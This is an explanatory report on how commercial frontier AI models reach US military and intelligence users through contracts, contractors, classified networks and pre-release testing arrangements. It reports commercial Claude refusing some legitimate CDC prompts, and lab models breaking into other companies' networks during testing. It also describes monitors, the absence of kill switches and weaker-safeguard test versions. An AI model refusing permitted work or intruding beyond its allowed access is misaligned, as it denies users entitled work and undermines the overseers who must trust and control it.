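# Military and strategic use of frontier AI by technology companies, their leaders and defence contractors

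## How does a commercial AI model reach a military user?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies, most visibly those of the United States, now use the same kind of AI that companies sell to the public. These large language models learn patterns from huge collections of text and then write, summarise, answer questions or operate other software on request. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. A few private companies, known as AI laboratories, train them. They include Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), now owned by SpaceX. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gets the models directly from the laboratories and through defence contractors, companies that sell weapons, software or services to armed forces.

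Unlike a military radar, a commercial language model is designed mainly for civilian customers, and its behaviour comes from training, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Much of the argument about military AI is therefore about where the model runs, who can read what soldiers type into it, and who can change it or turn it off.

### From training to release

A model passes through roughly five stages. In training, the laboratory runs vast amounts of data through the system to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The laboratory's own staff then use the model for programming and research. Next, independent evaluators or government bodies test it for errors and dangerous abilities. In a restricted release, the laboratory gives access only to chosen organisations, and in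 a public release it opens the model to any customer. The stages overlap, and a laboratory can skip some of them.

A government may get access to a model before its public release, either to test it or to use it. Anthropic's Mythos model went through a long restricted release. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access. On 7 April 2026 it announced a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it also gave government partners access. The public still had no access on 1 May because the model was so good at finding unknown software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out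 Anthropic* (2026).

A laboratory can also make a government variant, a version configured for state users. The Pentagon began using one, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material, but Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case. When commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

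### From the laboratory to the analyst

Claude's route is unusually well documented because the lawsuit put much of it on the record. After a dispute over limits on use, the administration ordered the Pentagon and its contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their networks by 29 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing it on classified networks, which carry secret government information.

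Anthropic can shape the model through training, including what it refuses, until the weights are finished. It then hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

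Next, the model needs to run on computers approved to hold secrets. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes the Impact Levels the Pentagon uses to rate cloud systems. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers classified data and level 7 covers top secret material. In November 2024 Claude became available on Amazon's cloud inside a level 6 environment belonging to Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Palantir and Amazon were among a limited number of firms with level 6 accreditation, according to the companies' announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted. An AI laboratory without that accreditation has to work through a firm that has it, or wait. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the full process, from a call for proposals to permission to operate on a network, can take up to 18 months, according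 to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Once the model runs there, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy, which sets out what customers may do, is therefore only a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. In its brief, Anthropic denies having any "back door or remote kill switch" and adds that its security-cleared engineers could touch a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its oversight. The Pentagon can shut the model down, and whoever runs the servers can probably do so physically, though this is an inference from how hosting works. Much of this evidence comes from a declaration that Anthropic submitted, which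 calls for some caution, although the government did not rebut it despite having every reason to.

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By May government lawyers had shifted to warning that the software might arrive with restrictions the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes one of the appeal judges, Gregory Katsas, doubting that it mattered whether the worry concerned the present model or the next, since the military would need a completely different one within three months. He had a point, because a supplier with no control over the running copy still has a good deal of influence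 over its replacement, and sample prompts cannot reveal everything in a system whose inner workings nobody can fully read. The same is true of every other laboratory's models, though, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

The contractor's software sits between the cloud and the user. Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform joins a customer's scattered databases into one map of the things the organisation deals with and the actions it can take. A language model, which might be GPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, then works on that map. Palantir's *AIP architecture* describes permission controls that limit what each person and each AI agent (a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself) may do, and a log of every action that either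 takes. Queries are probably most visible at this layer, especially to the customer's own administrators. Palantir's list of supported models explains that those administrators also choose which families of models their users can reach, so they can cut off access to any of them. Palantir promises in *AIP security and privacy* that outside model providers neither read nor keep prompts. All of this is general product documentation, and a classified installation may differ, but the documentation agrees with the court record that the laboratory cannot see users' queries.

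The contractor can change the model's answers without altering its weights, by choosing which data the model receives and which standing instructions go with each question.

The final user is an analyst or planner who reads the output on a screen. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes Palantir demonstrations in which the chatbot suggests what type of enemy unit is present, proposes responses such as an air strike or a ground team, and helps to map routes and assign electronic jamming. These demonstrations are evidence of what the software can do, but not of how soldiers have used it. The user can ignore the answer or ask again, but has no other control over the model.

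The Pentagon can do more with a commercial model than its own users can, but less than an owner could. Stanley has said that it will customise commercial models with its own data and license the software instead of owning it. To modify an AI system without the contractor's help, it also needs the contractor to grant it the necessary intellectual property rights, as Trope (2026) points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Having a working copy of the system does not give it those rights.

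Other laboratories have arranged the middle of the chain differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that check the traffic for forbidden uses), keeps the right to update it, and has security-cleared employees involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI can check for misuse in a way that Anthropic could not. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much its staff would see on a classified network. Google gave up more control. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to press accounts summarised in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune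 (2026) that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

### What the military uses models for

News reports often group together activities that carry very different risks. The Pentagon sorts its AI projects into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise functions, as Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. Dividing military uses of AI into five kinds is more helpful.

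Office work has the most users, and a mistake in it usually causes delays. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models in unclassified work, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. Stanley's examples include searching federal law to meet legislative requirements. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work is printing briefing papers, filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points.

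In intelligence analysis, the model reads reports and intercepted or collected material and condenses it for a person. In planning and targeting support, the model proposes what to do, such as which course of action to take or which unit to use. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the command software that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, does both. A Pentagon spokesperson said that it can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Maven also contains separate image-recognition software that picks out objects in drone video and satellite pictures. That work began in 2017, before frontier language models existed. A headline about AI finding targets may refer to either technology, and Stanley's testimony that Maven and a companion data platform enabled strikes on some 13,000 targets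 does not distinguish between them.

Cyber operations, which involve breaking into computer systems or defending them, need no conventional weapon, and a model's programming skill applies to them directly. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon and other security agencies were already using Claude for purposes including cyber operations, intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning.

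Control of weapons means that the model's output moves or fires something. Anthropic's policy always forbade lethal autonomous warfare, and Google has treated this use separately from other uses. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, and extended Gemini to classified networks two months later. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the device itself. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that can still take instructions from a distant server.

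It is also not possible to tell what a model is used for just from the network it runs on. The Next Web noted in its coverage of the Google deal that classified networks handle mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, but a contract to put Gemini on those networks does not mean that Gemini is used for all three.

### The laboratories' own rules before July 2025

AI laboratories used to restrict military use more tightly. OpenAI's usage policy banned it outright until January 2024, when the company deleted the ban but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after employees protested against its part in the original Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack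 for Classified Work* (2026) describes the removal as part of a longer retreat from principles written under pressure. Anthropic entered the defence market early, through other companies. In November 2024 it announced with Palantir and Amazon that US intelligence and defence agencies could use its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the models would run on one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems. Meta had just opened its Llama models to defence partners too, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. When the Pentagon signed contracts with four laboratories in July 2025, Anthropic, which had the strongest public reputation for caution among them, already had a way into classified work.

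### Four grades of evidence

Because of secrecy, it matters what kind of source supports each claim. Published documents such as contracts, court rulings and written testimony are the most reliable, since anyone can check the wording, but they can still mislead. The Pentagon reported hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil in a press release of 1 May 2026, while Stanley gave the number as over 60,000 in testimony two weeks later. The two figures may refer to different things. A legal brief is good evidence of what a party claims, but the claim may be false.

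A named official's statement is the next strongest evidence. When Michael told CNBC that relying on a single AI supplier was irresponsible, he was publicly accountable for the remark, though officials also have policies to defend. An anonymous report is weaker because readers cannot judge the source's knowledge or motives. In late April 2026, Axios relied on an unnamed source for Google's "all lawful use" terms. The Pentagon announced an agreement with Google days later, which confirmed that a deal existed but did not by itself confirm every reported clause.

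Inference is the weakest grade of evidence, and much of what people believe about military AI rests on it. For example, Palantir was the military's main channel to Claude, and Palantir's Maven system drafts summaries and plans. That Claude wrote some of those drafts during the Iran war is a reasonable guess, but these two facts don't prove it, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced.

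## What do the contracts and official announcements show?

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop workflows for AI agents, and the office expected them to learn more about national security needs in the process. The announcement included no terms, model names or delivery dates.

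The terms were not public until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* covers the four original agreements and later amendments. The government had blacked out large parts of many documents.

The Pentagon and OpenAI also say that two of the documents, which contain a clause on "minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI's models, were drafts released by mistake. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the lawsuit sought only final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. That reversal is a reason to treat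 the other documents with some care too, though The Intercept reports no such dispute about the terms that all four agreements share.

### One contract, three descriptions

The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement-database record named after the contract number, reproduces the notice. OpenAI would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" is the military's word for running the organisation). OpenAI described the same contract as a pilot project to improve administration, and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, data about programmes and purchases, and cyber defence. In the contract papers, the aim of all four agreements is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications including warfighting, automated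 decisions, logistics and intelligence.

These descriptions are compatible, since one agreement can cover both medical appointments and war planning. But anyone who read only OpenAI's post would have thought the project was administrative. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

### What each side gives the other

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that goes well beyond a normal software sale. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, brief them on its missions and the threats it faces, and share its plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies", so they could affect what the companies build and when they release it.

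In return, the companies provide access to their best language models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They brief officials on how the models perform, their present and likely future uses, and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use. Some of this happens in classified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants decide what to do as a simulated real-world situation develops.

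The Pentagon hoped that the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If a model keeps misreading one type of intelligence report, for instance, the Pentagon can under these terms hand over a test set that exposes the failure, and the laboratory can adjust the model and try again. A supplier that hears and comments on the customer's plans also has a good chance to influence what the customer buys next.

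Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the laboratories and the Pentagon work together. She said company engineers work "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language that The Intercept quotes is better evidence that they work closely together than that they work on those particular systems, because "intelligence analysis" and "autonomous systems" can cover surveillance and weapons but also cover many other uses.

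### Unreleased models and blacked-out pages

The Intercept's account mentions no clause that entitles the Pentagon to use a model before its public release. The closest is a promise of access to the companies' best models, which may or may not include unreleased ones. The 2025 announcement is just as ambiguous, since it refers to the most advanced capabilities that US industry "has to offer".

The visible terms give Pentagon officials early information about likely future applications and about risks that coming models might bring. A briefing is much less useful than a working copy of a model, but it lets the military plan for a new ability before most other customers know about it.

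The absence of a clause on unreleased models is weak evidence that the Pentagon has no access to them, because the redactions fall where one would expect to find such a clause. As the projects grew, amendments added new deliverables, which are what a company must hand over. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the February 2026 amendment that extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, only the heading is readable in a section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The heading suggests that the Pentagon is paying for work on special versions of OpenAI's models. The redacted text could describe how those versions differ from the public ones and how early the Pentagon gets them.

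The government also blacked out everything in that amendment under the heading "System Oversight". The papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That may be less serious than it sounds, because the comparison is between OpenAI's later contract and its competitors' earlier ones. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent classified-network agreements with the other suppliers.

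### Should suppliers forecast their own risks?

Under the contracts, the companies also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they try to predict what could go wrong with their future products. According to the contracts, the laboratories can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of the technology. This is somewhat reasonable, since a laboratory knows about a model in training before anyone outside does, and the Pentagon cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

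Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the arrangement is dangerous. She objects mainly that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own product. She calls letting laboratories judge life-and-death risks a "subversion of democratic processes", and she wants independent assessment instead.

She also finds that the laboratories' forecasts so far offer little evidence and are skewed towards risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. The bias she describes therefore includes a temptation to stress these risks as well as to hide faults, since a company that warns of an arms race also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI. None of the forecasts made under these contracts is public, so it is impossible to check whether they have the same slant.

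Khlaaf also points to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. She thinks this calls into question whether the laboratories are fit to help build safeguards. The incidents do suggest that the laboratories can misjudge their own systems. But the disclosures are also some evidence that a supplier will report bad news about its own product, at least when outsiders have already been harmed.

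She is right to be alarmed if the Pentagon uses the forecasts in place of testing. If they are one input among several, a self-interested forecast does limited harm, because somebody can compare it with test results. The early signs were not reassuring. When DefenseScoop asked after the 2025 awards how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models, a defence official described what the contracts were for. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* records Khlaaf's view that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these awards allowed. She noted that the Pentagon had also recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new equipment works before troops depend on it.

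### What "up to $200 million" means

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government is committed to spending only the amount it obligates, which it pays to the company later. HigherGov's record shows that the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1% of the ceiling. When the record last changed, on 31 March 2026, the total had grown by one dollar and the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

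The ceiling doesn't guarantee the company any amount of work either. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies compete for task orders, which are separate jobs under the overall agreement. A company could therefore hold a $200 million agreement and earn very little from it, and the combined ceiling of $800 million is a very poor guide to what the Pentagon will spend.

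Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* drew attention to a $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training" with the military's cyberwarfare command. The command awarded the one-year contract in October 2025 and obligated the full sum, according to the procurement record at HigherGov. That is about 75% more than the Pentagon had obligated under the contract that made the headlines.

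The military may use OpenAI's models more than this record suggests, since the record covers only one agreement with one company and stops in March 2026. If the Pentagon reaches a model through Palantir or a cloud company, the money may well appear under that firm's contract. A month before the record last changed, OpenAI agreed to extend its work to classified networks, but the record shows no new money for it. The database may be behind, the funds may come from another budget, or OpenAI may have done the early work cheaply in the hope of larger orders.

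Spending can also reach a contract's ceiling, so a high ceiling is best read as room to expand quickly. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that an agreement with Scale AI, a company that prepares and analyses data, grew from $100 million to $500 million between September 2025 and May 2026. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public-sector business, said that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal.

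The public would have trouble checking any of this. All of these OpenAI awards are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson explains that such agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, and that the government has been phasing out anonymous access to the database that did list them. Its replacement requires a login. Poulson also found two fake $1 awards to OpenAI in official records, which a security researcher had planted to expose a weakness. The $2 million figure is still credible because it matches the amount in the Pentagon's June 2025 notice.

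### GenAI.mil and its users

The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes, but some staff could already use commercial models. CDAO's announcement lists an Army workspace built on software from the company Ask Sage, as well as models embedded in data platforms such as Maven. Use became widespread with GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon unveiled in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

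Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on the platform. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but the dispute over usage limits kept Claude off. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a military version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, and a version of Grok were added on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's part took about half a year, counting from the February start date in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

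All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can set up a custom version for a recurring task such as filling out travel forms. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

The number of GenAI.mil users has grown fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* gives a figure of one million unique users after two months. The official total was 1.3 million by the beginning of May 2026 and 1.7 million by July, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. In September, a senior Pentagon official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The earlier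 totals seem to include everyone who had ever used the platform. If both counts are right, about two-thirds of the people with access now use GenAI.mil in a given week, which would be an unusually high rate for office software.

A count of users does not measure how useful the platform is, though, and some of the use is compulsory. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes one anonymous official who turns away any staff member whose work has not been through AI at least once, to force people to learn the skill. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes there could produce as much as four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. These are two people's impressions, but both suggest that staff have a model that is not yet built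 into their daily work.

The second official also said that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, which seems to conflict with the Pentagon's statistics. The Pentagon's counts have varied, but Stanley put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000 by July, and the Navy photographed a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build them that month. The official may have meant software that acts independently across several systems, while the Pentagon may be counting any chatbot that a user has set up with standing instructions. Without a published definition, it is hard to tell from the agent figures how much work the models do by themselves.

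Edwards's article also lists seven companies as already having products on the platform at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Edwards seems to have confused the platform with the separate agreements for classified networks. In the same article, Stanley describes a plan to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, and ChatGPT did not reach even the unclassified platform until the end of August.

### Eight companies on classified networks

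The Pentagon announced those separate agreements on 1 May 2026. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, which stretches the term. SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google train frontier models, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are included largely because they own the data centres where models run. Nvidia, best known for chips, is supplying its open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify.

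Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, is the most unusual company on the list because it had not released a model. Its spokeswoman described the agreement as a "shared understanding" and a first step, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that he wanted open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones, and Reflection is working on open models. These have a clear appeal after the quarrel with Anthropic, because the Pentagon could keep its own copy of an open model and retrain it without asking the company that made it.

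The agreements were at different stages. Some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The 1 May announcement did not include when the models would be available or how much the Pentagon would pay, if anything. DefenseScoop asked for more information and got no reply, so it was also unclear which companies had full permission to operate on the networks.

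Firmer evidence of use came in September, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that everything involving Maven or Palantir had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Vincent's report of these remarks is good evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models had reached Maven, but weaker evidence of their quality, because Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic and offered no test results.

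Congress was apparently no better informed about the terms than the press. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She gave him until 20 July to provide the full text of all eight agreements and to say whether the terms were the same for each company, why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, and how it compared the accuracy of different suppliers' models. Warren is a determined critic of the administration, but she was in a good position to know what it had told her. She also objected that the Pentagon's evidence of success was a count of users, prompts and agents, which does not show whether the answers were any good.

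### Training on classified data

When an analyst asks a model on a classified network to summarise a secret report, the model processes the text for that session without changing its weights. Training the model on such reports would change the weights, making information from the reports part of the model. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing an unnamed US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

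The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for companies to train copies of their models on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first try the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed companies to train image-recognition systems for the military, but the plan was the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data.

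Training would probably teach the model the military's abbreviations, places and reporting habits, so users would not have to explain them each time. But Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model could reveal something like an agent's name to military users who lack the right clearance. His warning appears in myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the MIT Technology Review report. A database can check a reader's clearance before it opens a file, but no equivalent check exists for a fact that training has spread across billions of weights. The Pentagon could keep a separate model for each group of cleared users, though that would cost more and lose some of the benefit of combining the data.

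It is unclear whether the training has begun. DefenseScoop described the models on GenAI.mil in September as "military-tuned", but that platform handles unclassified work, and tuning can mean as little as new instructions or fewer refusals. Stanley's plan to customise commercial models with the Pentagon's own data does not specify secret data. The contract section on refining OpenAI's "mission models" might show whether training has begun on that company's models, but the government redacted the whole section.

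## Does the military get frontier models before the public does?

A small number of government specialists get frontier models before the public does, but most of the military gets them later. In April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects secret government networks, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while ordinary customers had no access to it. Staff on GenAI.mil didn't get ChatGPT until the end of August, although the public has had it since 2022.

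The government has five ways to get a frontier model before the public does. In each case, it matters whether officials only test the model, use it to protect their own systems, or use it in operations.

| Route | What the government gets | What the record shows | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Unreleased models, some with weaker safeguards | Testing | Named officials |
| The 30-day window in the June 2026 order | Models with strong hacking abilities, before selected companies | No confirmed use of the window | Text of the order |
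| Restricted release | A model that the public cannot use | Testing and defence; offensive use is uncertain | Anonymous reports |
| Government variant | A version that refuses less | Operational use | Court record and company statements |
| Laboratory findings | Results from a model that stays in the laboratory | Defensive use | Joint statement by two laboratories |

### Testing before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluate their models before launch. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements earlier. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, some of CAISI's evaluations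 covered unreleased models, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings.

The laboratories also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need these because they can't easily tell whether a model is able to write an attack program if it refuses to try. CAISI therefore sometimes handles a version that is more dangerous than anything the public will get.

All of this work is testing by CAISI, a civilian agency. Neither account suggests that CAISI passes the models on to the armed forces. The results could still be useful to them, since testing what a new model can break into also helps predict what foreign hackers may soon be able to do. But CAISI is not well equipped to do much more than test. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that it lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

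### The 30-day window

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a much larger role. Section 3 gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government early access if it does, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will also get it early.

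Under the executive order, the government's early access covers up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model to "other trusted partners", and the public gets it later still. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* instead describes this period as the 30 days before publication. Mythos Preview's partners had that model to themselves for at least eight weeks. If a covered model followed the same schedule after a full 30-day window, the government would have it about 12 weeks before the public.

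The clause does not limit the government to testing during that time. It uses the word "access", although the order uses "assess" just before, for the classified benchmark. The order's stated purposes include protecting computer systems and rapidly deploying the best technology "to confront any and all threats to our country". Nothing in section 3 would prevent the NSA from using a covered model in an operation before its release.

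This may not have been the intent. Section 2 is about cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their networks, creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and offers covered models, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. Access under section 3 is also subject to requirements, including some on "use", so a company could presumably insist that its model be used only for testing. That limit would be set by the framework or an agreement with the company, not by the order itself.

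The White House kept the framework voluntary, and section 3 of the order cannot be read as a basis for compulsory licensing. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of access. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

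Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objecting that the label is compulsory even if giving access is voluntary. He argues that the NSA applies the label using a secret benchmark that a company can neither see nor contest. He is right about the text, but the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model unless the company supplies the model. In practice, the compulsory label probably applies mainly to models that are already released.

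### How the government has carried out the order

The 60 days ended on 1 August. A week later the process was taking shape, but many of its details were still confidential, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He also did not confirm that the early-access arrangement was fully running or that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* notes.

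The five companies with CAISI agreements are the obvious candidates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that Anthropic reacted favourably to the order, but that does not show that it has handed over a model under the framework.

Kosiba's "all" may also mean only the models on the market, as ExecutiveGov interprets it, in which case the NSA wanted a wide choice more than early access. But the NSA's talks with developers seem to serve both the testing programme and the agency's wish to acquire new models faster. The NSA could use a service hosted by the company or a copy in a government-controlled environment. Either way, an analyst could use the model for real work as easily as for a test, unless an agreement or an internal rule forbade it.

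In August the White House told leading developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Testing before release is arguably more valuable for these models, because a company can withdraw or restrict a model it hosts but can't recall weights that people have copied. The exclusion would presumably cover open models from Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May.

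By December there were signs that the government was doing more than its officials had acknowledged. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not identify the models, the sources for this claim or the legal basis for the decisions.

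If VandeHei is right, the NSA already has some form of access to unreleased models, and the voluntary system has more force than the order suggests. A laboratory might well accept a "voluntary" delay because it sells to the same government and has watched that government try to cut off Anthropic. But this would be evidence of testing and of control over releases, not that the NSA has used an unreleased model in an operation.

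### Mythos Preview and other restricted releases

The government is one of several customers in a restricted release. Anthropic at first gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview and named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the unnamed organisations, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Axios that the agency was using the model, and one said that its use was spreading within the Pentagon. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, according to its own article, *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

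At the time, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was defending that label in court. But the White House was already discussing with Anthropic how to deploy its Mythos model across the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

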